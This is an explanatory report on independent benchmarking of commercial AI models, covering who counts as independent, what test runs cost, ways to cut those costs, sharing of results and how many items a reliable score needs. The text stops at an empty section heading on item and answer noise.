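# Independent Benchmarks of Commercial AI Models: Their Costs, Their Weak Points and the Withholding of Test Questions

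## Independent benchmarks, who runs them and how a test run works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to measure and compare AI models. Developers run benchmarks on their own models and publish the scores at release. An independent benchmark is one that someone outside the company runs to check the developer's claims and compare the model with its rivals. The strongest models on the market are commercial, meaning that the developer sells them as a service and outsiders cannot download their weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Outsiders can test such a model only by sending it questions and reading the answers, and they pay for each answer.

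Outside tests matter because a developer that reports its own scores has also chosen the test, the settings and which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, as saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside tester can give buyers and regulators a comparison that none of the sellers chose by putting the same questions to every company's model under the same settings.

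### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one test question or task, together with its answer key or grading rule. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure that turns item-level results into a summary score. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, plus any evidence that the scores track it. If a test of "general intelligence" consists mostly of coding problems, its design is at fault even if the content works.

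An evaluator also needs software to run the items and score the answers. The API (application programming interface) is the paid interface through which an outsider sends a prompt to a developer's model and receives the answer. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model in a test. It includes the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the limit on how many steps it may take, and the grading code. The grader, which decides whether an answer is right, can be a few lines of code that compare two strings, a suite of software tests, a human expert or, very often now, another language model. One pass of one model through all the items is a run, and a further pass with the same settings is a repeat.

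### One item, from prompt to grade

Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests and ranks models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combined nine benchmarks as of November 2026. One of them is HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions for which the model must write its own answers rather than choose from a list. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes this benchmark in enough detail to follow a single question through it.

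The harness takes the question from an internal copy of the dataset and puts it into a prompt with plain instructions and no worked examples. For a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, it normally sets the temperature to 0.6. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The harness then sends the prompt to the developer's API, the developer's computers run the model, and the API returns the answer as text. If the call fails, the harness retries up to 30 times, and a person looks at any question that still fails.

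Since the answer is free text, a second language model compares it with the answer key and decides whether the two are equivalent. The verdict is right or wrong, with no part marks. Artificial Analysis then computes what it calls pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the total number of attempts across all items, including repeats. On HLE-Diamond each model gets one attempt per question, so $k$ is 1,000 and our question is worth 0.1 percentage points. HLE-Diamond has a 10% weight in the Index, so the question is worth 0.01 points there. On GDP.pdf, another of the nine benchmarks, each model attempts 100 tasks five times, so $k$ is 500.

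Some items are jobs rather than questions. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that run over several weeks. The model gets a folder of spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet connection. It writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats for up to 500 turns, until the model submits its files. A panel of three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grades the work. All three companies also have models in the ranking, and Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce the bias a judge may have towards work from its own model family. AutomationBench-AA avoids this problem by using ordinary code to check the state of some simulated office applications at the end of the task. A model that has broken one of the task's guardrails gets zero, however much of the work it finished.

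A published summary score shows none of this, so readers can check these details only if the evaluator keeps the records. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in a public log viewer, where readers can look up any grade they doubt.

### What makes an evaluator independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It also separates authority over a test's design from control of the computers, money and model access needed to run it. In practice, this means asking who wrote the questions, who paid, who ran the test and who could block publication.

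An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests a model it did not build and whose results the developer does not control. Running the test and being free to publish it are therefore essential. Authorship of the items and the source of the money matter by degree. These are the usual answers for six kinds of evaluator:

| Evaluator | Who wrote the items | Who paid | Who ran the test | Who could block publication |
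|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing its own model | The developer, or the authors of a public benchmark | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Firm working on a developer's commission | Either side | The developer | The firm, sometimes on the developer's premises | Depends on the contract |
| Company that sells evaluations | The company or outside authors | Its customers, who may include developers | The company | The company |
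| University group | The group or other academics | Grants, sometimes with free API credits from developers | The group | Normally nobody outside it |
| Government institute | The institute or its partners | The taxpayer | The institute | The government, and the developer if the access agreement says so |
| Lone hobbyist | The hobbyist | The hobbyist | The hobbyist | Nobody |

A developer's own test can look more independent than it is. When a company runs a well-known public benchmark on its new model, outsiders have written the questions, but the company chooses the settings and can leave a bad result out of the announcement.

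Commissioned tests vary with the contract. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluators typically gain access when a leading developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and that the developer sets the terms in both cases. New laws have changed this only a little so far. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate qualified verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large developers from 2028.

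Evaluators and developers have both published what they think independence requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter in September 2026 about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out ownership by a developer, other significant business with it and any payment that depends on the findings, and requires that evaluators have full editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly bars evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

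A pilot at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to classify an evaluation as independent. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks inside the company reviewing its alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab takes no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. The tests under review are OpenAI's own, though Transluce may add some of its own. OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Transluce has editorial control of the report, but OpenAI sees it first and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The lab therefore does well on financial independence but only partly well on freedom to publish. It has promised to disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined, which will at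 least help readers judge the limits on its access.

Companies that sell evaluations have a different weakness. Developers usually have no say over what these companies publish, but they may be customers. Truong and colleagues warn that a firm that builds and runs a benchmark and also sells access or consulting may subtly shape the test to suit paying clients. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) see the same conflict in any evaluator that takes developers' money or sells them services.

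Often one organisation writes a benchmark's questions and another runs the test. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, wrote IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and Artificial Analysis runs it (Ai2, 2026). An IFBench score for an OpenAI model is independent in every respect, but Ai2 also trains language models, so a score for one of those comes from a test that the model's own developer wrote. The same organisation can therefore be independent of some models on a leaderboard but not others.

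University groups rely mostly on grants. Philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap for outside assessments, but Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient. Some groups also accept API credits from the developers they test. Adan and colleagues consider grant money to be under the evaluator's control, but credits only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

Government institutes have public money and official standing, and many of them work together. NAAIMES (2026), a network of ten members that includes the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya, writes shared guidance on evaluation, but membership does not mean that an institute carries out full evaluations itself. Adan and colleagues found that in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili, while Singapore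 and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. In the United States, the standards agency NIST opened a programme in July 2026 that tests submitted models on data it keeps out of their training and then posts the results (ANSI, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the initial focus is on models that handle images as well as text.

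Of the groups in the table, hobbyists who work alone and pay for their own tests have the fewest ties to developers. That independence doesn't show that their benchmarks are good, since nobody else may have checked the answer key. They also still reach the model through an account that the developer can close.

That kind of influence doesn't require a contract clause. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, for missing it and argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and evaluators who want to return the following year have a reason to be lenient. These criticisms of the standard do not prove that any evaluator has skewed a result, but they do mean that "nobody could block publication"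 is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

### Costly and fragile scores

A benchmark is costly when an evaluator must spend a lot of money or skilled labour to get a score worth trusting. The costs include generating the model's answers, repeating runs, grading, and writing and checking the test questions. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* says the expense is especially difficult for startups and academic labs. Governments also have to ration their resources. UK AISI, the British government's institute, summarises advice from its French counterpart on what to prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are all limited.

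A score is fragile if it changes for reasons other than the model's ability. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

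Such differences can arise in many ways. Four popular software libraries for running benchmarks differ in the prompt wording and temperature they use for this same test, according to The Decoder. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold has a huge effect. The test machine also matters. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, under six different limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limit, a brief spike in memory use can shut down the virtual computer, so that a model fails a task it would otherwise have finished. Answer keys also contain mistakes (Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath), and a model trained on the questions can score higher without being more able. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best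 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### An evaluator with 200 items

Suppose a small evaluator wants to compare ten commercial models on 200 unpublished questions it has written, each with one correct answer. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so a model that answers 140 correctly scores 70%. Running the test once on every model produces 2,000 answers, and running it five times produces 10,000. The ten models form 45 pairs, and someone will want to know which model is better in each pair.

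This evaluator wrote the questions, pays for the testing, runs the harness and can publish without anyone's permission, so it is about as independent as an outsider can be. It still has to send its questions to the models through the developers' APIs, so by the end of the first run every developer on the list has been sent the text of all 200, though not the answer key.

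## What it costs to test a commercial model

Developers charge for their models by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each API has a price for input tokens, which make up the prompt, and a higher price for output tokens, which the model writes. A reasoning model writes much of its output before it begins its answer, and the evaluator pays the output price for these "thinking tokens" too. The evaluator also pays for grading, the virtual computers that agents work on, the test questions and the staff.

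### The cost formula

For $M$ models, $N$ items and $R$ passes through the items, the total cost is

$$C = \sum_{m=1}^{M} R\,N\left(i_m\,p^{\text{in}}_m + o_m\,p^{\text{out}}_m + g + v\right) + W + S$$

Here $i_m$ and $o_m$ are the average numbers of input and output tokens per item for model $m$, and the two $p$ terms are its prices per token. Grading one answer costs $g$, and running the virtual computer for one attempt costs $v$. $W$ is the cost of writing and checking the items, and $S$ is the cost of staff. The costs inside the brackets recur with every answer, but an evaluator pays $W$ once and can spread it over every model it tests.

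Take the evaluator with 200 unpublished questions and ten models. Suppose an answer takes 10,000 output tokens, most of them thinking, at $25 per million. That was the output price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. One run then costs

$$200 \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{\$25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$50$$

Models give different answers on different tries, so a benchmark may test each one five times. For ten models, that makes 50 runs, which cost $2,500. The other token costs are small. If each question is 500 tokens long and input costs $5 per million tokens, input adds $25 across all 50 runs. If a grading model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 for each answer, the 10,000 grades cost about $40 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)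 lists those prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

The same design costs far more if the items are agent tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on nine benchmarks with shared harnesses and tracks their costs. Its 21,730 attempts with nine models cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is an average of $1.84 per attempt, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $18,400. The average includes both very cheap and very expensive models, so an evaluator who tests only the strongest models should expect to pay more.

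Agents are expensive partly because the harness resends all the earlier steps each time it asks the model for a new one. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the job takes 100 steps. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or about 5 million in total. At $5 per million, that's $25 of input for one attempt at one item. Developers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the repeated part of a prompt and charging less to read it again. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI took 90% off for cache reads on GPT-6 Astra and added 25% for cache writes. Those terms would cut the $25 to about $3.

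### Writing the items and paying the staff

Benchmark makers seldom publish what they pay for questions, so $W$ is the hardest term to estimate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they worked with 14 specialised data partners to make the benchmark's 206 tasks, which cover fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. If we simply assume that one expert spends four hours writing an item and another spends one hour checking it, both at $100 an hour, each item costs $500 and the set of 200 costs $100,000. That is forty times the $2,500 for the models' answers. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that $100,000, the questions would cost more than the answers.

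Those items also stop being useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another, and individual items can saturate long before the whole test does. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. When it launched, seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses only the other 40 in its index, although people had to write and check all 70.

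Tasks that need a human comparison cost even more. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, includes 71 attempts by human experts, each allowed up to eight hours. That could mean more than 500 hours of skilled work before anyone tests a model.

An evaluator who uses a published benchmark doesn't have to write the test but still needs engineers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of work on Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 70 benchmarks that all run on the same free software from UK AISI. Volunteers adapt published tests to that software in five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. They then compare their scores with the published ones and investigate gaps of more than 5%, which are fairly common.

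### What evaluators have actually spent

In 2025 Artificial Analysis disclosed what it had spent on running seven popular benchmarks. Testing OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cost $2,767, while testing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, cost $109. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that o1 generated more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million. o1 therefore cost 25 times as much while generating about eight times as many tokens, and its higher price per token accounts for most of the remaining difference. Testing twelve reasoning models cost about $5,200 in total, while testing more than 80 other models cost about $2,400.

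The Decoder reported that by June 2026 a full run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then had ten parts, cost $9,940 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. One part, the exam-style test Humanity's Last Exam, cost about $2,200 for Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called the highest cost of any model it had evaluated on that test.

For newer models the firm gives a cost per task. It was $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. This figure is a weighted average, so multiplying it by the number of tasks would not give the total cost. The 3,000 short questions of one benchmark make up more than half of the 5,156 items in the index but have only 15% of the weight.

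The token counts allow a better estimate. The model wrote 275 million output tokens, which cost $11,000 at $40 per million. It also read 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred times as many, because most of the index now consists of long agent tasks. Even if the 98% cache discount had applied to all the input tokens, they would have added about $4,500. The run therefore cost roughly $15,500 or more, before grading and virtual computers. An outsider would have to spend that much to repeat the leading index on the leading model. The figure isn't directly comparable with 2025 costs because the tests have changed completely.

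Most evaluators run one benchmark at a time. In April 2026, Hugging Face collected prices for testing one model or agent once on a whole benchmark. The last column below shows the highest price divided by the number of items in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Cost of one evaluation | Highest cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 science tasks | $0.19 to $77 | $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 | $5 |
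| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 papers whose results the agent must reproduce | $2 to $510 | $11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 | $32 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate from scratch | about $9,500 | $475 |

Many of these prices are for models that developers have since replaced, so they are more useful for comparing benchmarks than for estimating the cost of a new test. Prices within a row vary with the model, harness and token limit. Spending more often doesn't improve the result. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of harness and model cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

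Costs other than tokens can be large here, though they hardly mattered for the 200 questions. In MLE-Bench the model trains other models, and renting the graphics processors costs $2,700, about half the bill. In PaperBench an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in API fees. Grading the attempt costs $66 with a small judge model and about $830 with a stronger one, which is about twice the cost of the attempt itself. OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also made a version that skips running the code, because many groups can't afford the full one.

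People with small budgets test less. When the Inspect Evals volunteers can't afford to run a whole dataset, they run a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10 to 20% of the items. Abbas and colleagues admit that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. For $100, a tester can run the full set of 200 questions twice on one model or, at HAL's average price, pay for 54 agent attempts.

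### Why the list price is a poor guide

The formula includes both prices and token counts, but an evaluator knows only the prices in advance. For *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the costs of every pair of models on every set, 252 comparisons in all. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price produced the higher bill. If the same rate held for the ten models in our example, list prices would put about ten of the 45 pairs in the wrong order.

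Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but it cost $643 across all nine sets while GPT-5.2 cost $527. On one competition mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000. To check that thinking tokens were the cause, the researchers recalculated every bill with those tokens priced at zero. The number of reversals, in which the model with the lower list price cost more, fell by 70%.

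In the paper's most extreme reversal, the "cheaper" model cost 28 times as much as the other. That comparison, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, needs some care because the paper's wording implies that Haiku was not using extended thinking. Where both models used it, the largest gap the paper mentions is 6.2 times, which is still enough to put a test well over budget.

An evaluator could estimate the full cost with a pilot, running 20 of the 200 items once on each model for about $50 and scaling up from the tokens each model used. The estimate would be rough. When Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the same model repeatedly, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Averaging over many questions smooths out much of this variation, but averaging over only 20 would smooth out less.

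Most commercial reasoning models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason, and the evaluator has to choose a level. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. Choosing low effort would cut the bill by 90%, but the developer could fairly object that the result understates the model's ability. The last few points are often the most expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at maximum effort, for $3.76 per task, and 65 at the next setting down, for $2.72.

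### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

The price of any fixed level of performance has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The estimate is firmer for science questions and competition mathematics than for software engineering, where the data were so sparse that the error range includes no fall at all. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, averaged over mathematics, science and games.

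But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in their data, which may explain the wide range. Both trends can occur together because the total cost is price times quantity. In their example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times more.

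The same thing happened on a smaller scale with two Anthropic models. Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task. But the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5, and its cost per task was still 20% higher. Prices per token can also rise from one flagship to the next. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

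Evaluators also raise the cost of testing when they replace easy tests with longer ones. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its index because the leading models had saturated it, and shifted the weight towards agent tasks. Testing Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per index task in September and $13.04 in October, after the next major revision. Some of the increase may come from a change in how the firm averages the cost per task, from a simple average in June to a weighted one by November. The rest comes from harder tasks, since the model and its effort setting were the same.

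If the same ability gets so much cheaper every year, an evaluator short of money could save a lot by waiting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matches GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier in September, on the current version of the index at about 15% of the cost per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a similar example from mathematics, where a score that took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 took 5 million in December. Each token cost more in December, but the score still became about three times cheaper to reach.

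However, the savings come from testing a different model. Checking what OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra requires testing GPT-6 Astra, and waiting does little to lower its price. In the data Gundlach and colleagues used, companies almost never changed what they charged for an existing proprietary model. By the time a cheap equivalent appears, buyers have already made their decisions without an outside score. Waiting makes sense for research on what AI can do at a given level of ability, or on how well a testing method works, but not for checking a new release. The model people most want checked may also be the most expensive. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for intelligence on Artificial Analysis' page and last of 73 models for cost.

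### Ways to cut the bill

Large benchmarks contain many redundant questions. If exactly the same models get two questions wrong, the second question adds almost nothing to the ranking. A method called tinyBenchmarks uses this redundancy to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, from 100 questions instead of about 14,000, with an error of about 2%.

It relies on item response theory, a set of statistical tools from educational testing. In one common version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

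$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The method starts from the answers that many earlier models gave to all the questions and estimates these numbers for each item. It then groups items that behave alike, keeps one from each group as an "anchor", and gives the anchor a weight that reflects the size of its group. A new model answers only the anchors, and the weighted results give an estimate of its score on the full exam.

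An item provides $a^2 P(1-P)$ of information about a model's ability, which is largest when the model has an even chance of success. With $a = 1$, an item that a model gets right half the time provides 0.25, while one that it gets right 95% of the time provides less than 0.05, so one well-chosen question can provide as much information as five easy ones.

Coarse-to-fine testing saves money by giving the full test to fewer models, rather than by shortening it for all of them. Flash-HELM applies this method to HELM, a large benchmark from 2022 that cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Every model first takes a small version of the test, and only those near the top go on to larger versions. Flash-HELM produced nearly the same ranking with between a hundredth and a two-hundredth of the original computing. For the 200-item test, the evaluator could run all ten models once on 40 questions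 for $100, then give the best four the full five passes for $1,000, for a total of $1,100 instead of $2,500. The other six models would get only a rough score, and they may include a good model that was unlucky on the first 40 questions.

The usual way to cut the cost of agent tests is a mid-difficulty filter, which keeps only the tasks that past agents completed between 30% and 70% of the time. It follows the same logic as the formula above. According to Hugging Face, the filter makes an agent test only 2 to 3.5 times cheaper if the agents' ranking is to stay the same. It would reduce the $18,400 bill to between $5,300 and $9,200.

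Much of the gap between a hundredfold saving and a threefold one comes from the size of the original tests. MMLU has thousands of questions, while SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, too few to cut a hundredfold. Agent tests are also expensive because each task is long, and removing some tasks doesn't shorten the rest. An agent makes many decisions in a row and can fail a task today that it finished yesterday, so one attempt at a well-chosen task is less informative than one answer to a well-chosen question. Past pass rates are less reliable too, because they depend on the harness as well as the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to agent tests, though, because the mid-difficulty filter had to preserve rankings when the harness changed and newer models arrived, which is harder than reproducing one existing table.

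The hundredfold figure is mostly irrelevant to our small evaluator. A test of 200 questions is already about the size that tinyBenchmarks aims for. Choosing the informative questions also requires past answers from many models, and a newly written, unpublished set has none. The evaluator would have to test the first several models on every question before it could start trimming the set.

### Sharing results

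Evaluators could also save money by reusing each other's results. AI companies, university groups, auditors and journalists may all run the same models on the same benchmark, and each usually publishes only a final percentage. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduced a common file format and a public database to make such results reusable. Each record has fields for who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings, the score and how to interpret it. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and answers. The project also provides software that converts the output of three widely used evaluation tools into this format.

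By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they call the estimate conservative because it leaves out reasoning models, agents and repeated runs. This figure is not the amount saved, since nobody would want to rerun every test.

A stored result can replace a new run only if the reader knows how its author got it. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older open model with published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the harnesses differed. In their own database, 98% of the rows omit which service or software ran the model. Hugging Face argues that reusing each expensive result just once would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests. That argument comes from members of the group behind the database, and such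 reuse would require much fuller records than most of the current ones.

Evaluators who withhold their questions can share scores and settings, but not the file of prompts and answers, because it would reveal the questions. Anyone who wants to check the results on the 200 questions has to pay for another run and needs the evaluator's help to do it.

### Who pays

A university group can probably afford $2,500, but agent tests with proper repeats cost far more. Running eight passes instead of one would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability. Gundlach and colleagues link these costs to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital to test many models but don't publish all their data.

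Such firms may also work with the companies they rank. Artificial Analysis wrote that it had "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Claude Fable 5, in the announcement where it ranked the model first in its index. That alone is no reason to doubt the score, but readers should know whether Anthropic paid for the work, and Artificial Analysis didn't say in the announcement.

Public and charitable money supports much of the shared infrastructure. UK AISI funded the development and upkeep of Inspect Evals, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for coordinating the volunteers. The volunteers' hours don't appear in any budget, and the project would cost considerably more if somebody had to hire them.

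Free API credits are the cheapest way for developers to help, since a credit saves the evaluator the full list price but costs the developer only the computing behind it. Developers can withdraw credits, as we have seen, and credits can also unintentionally bias a comparison. If three of the ten developers give credits, the evaluator can afford maximum effort and extra passes for those three models but may have to economise on the other seven. A careful evaluator would fix the settings and the number of passes before knowing who will donate, and would publish the list of donors. Credits also cover only tokens, so if all ten developers gave them, the evaluator with 200 questions would save about $2,500 but would still have to pay the people who wrote the questions.

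## How many questions and repeats a reliable score needs

A model that answers 140 of our 200 questions correctly scores 70%, but another 200 equally good questions might well have given 67% or 74%. Most readers care much more about the model's ability at this kind of question than about these particular 200. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a method for estimating how far off the score might be, which treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool.

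### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the standard deviation of the score across many imagined tests, each with a fresh sample of items. To derive it, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let $p$ be the model's true success rate over the whole pool. The variance of one result, its average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent results add, so the total for $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. Taking the square root gives

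$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The evaluator doesn't know $p$, so they use the observed score instead. For 70% on 200 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200}$, or 3.2 points. On a large test, the score roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 70% plus or minus 6.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

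### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model gets 134 questions right, or 67%. If the two models had answered separate samples of 200 questions, the variances of their scores would add, and the 3-point gap would have a standard error of 4.6 points. The true gap could then plausibly be from 12 points in favour of the first model to 6 points in favour of the second.

The evaluator can do better with a paired comparison, which gives both models the same questions and compares their results on each one. Say both models get the same 115 questions right and the same 41 wrong. Those 156 questions don't help decide which model is better. The first model alone gets 25 of the remaining 44 right, and the second alone gets the other 19. A fair coin tossed 44 times splits at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

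Pairing still cuts the standard error of the gap from 4.6 to 3.3 points for free. The saving depends on the correlation $r$ between the two models' results, which is about 0.5 here:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. By convention, evaluators call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two models are equal. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since luck pushes the measured gap down as often as up. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. For two models that both score near 70%, the number of items needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ is

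$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)(1-r)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,660 items per model if the models answer separate samples ($r = 0$), and about 1,830 if they answer the same items and $r$ is 0.5. The same formula shows what a test of a given size can do:

| Items | 95% interval around a score of 70% | Smallest detectable gap, separate samples | Smallest detectable gap, same items |
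|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | 25.7 points | 18.2 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 1,830 | ±2.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 3,660 | ±1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Miller also works through a 3-point example, gets 969 items, and advises that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two scores. If each score has a variance of 1/12 and they correlate at 0.5, the difference has a variance of 1/12, and the corrected answer is about 727 items. This is lower than our 1,830 because the example scores each item by the model's exact probability of a correct answer, which removes the luck of a single try. That scoring method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, so 1,000 items is, if anything, too low for them.

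Our evaluator also has 45 pairs of models to compare. Even if all ten models were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two "significant" differences on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 45 and raises the smallest detectable gap on 200 shared items from 9.1 to 13.3 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers such corrections too cautious when the comparisons share items, and recommends methods that account for the overlap.

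### Item noise and answer noise

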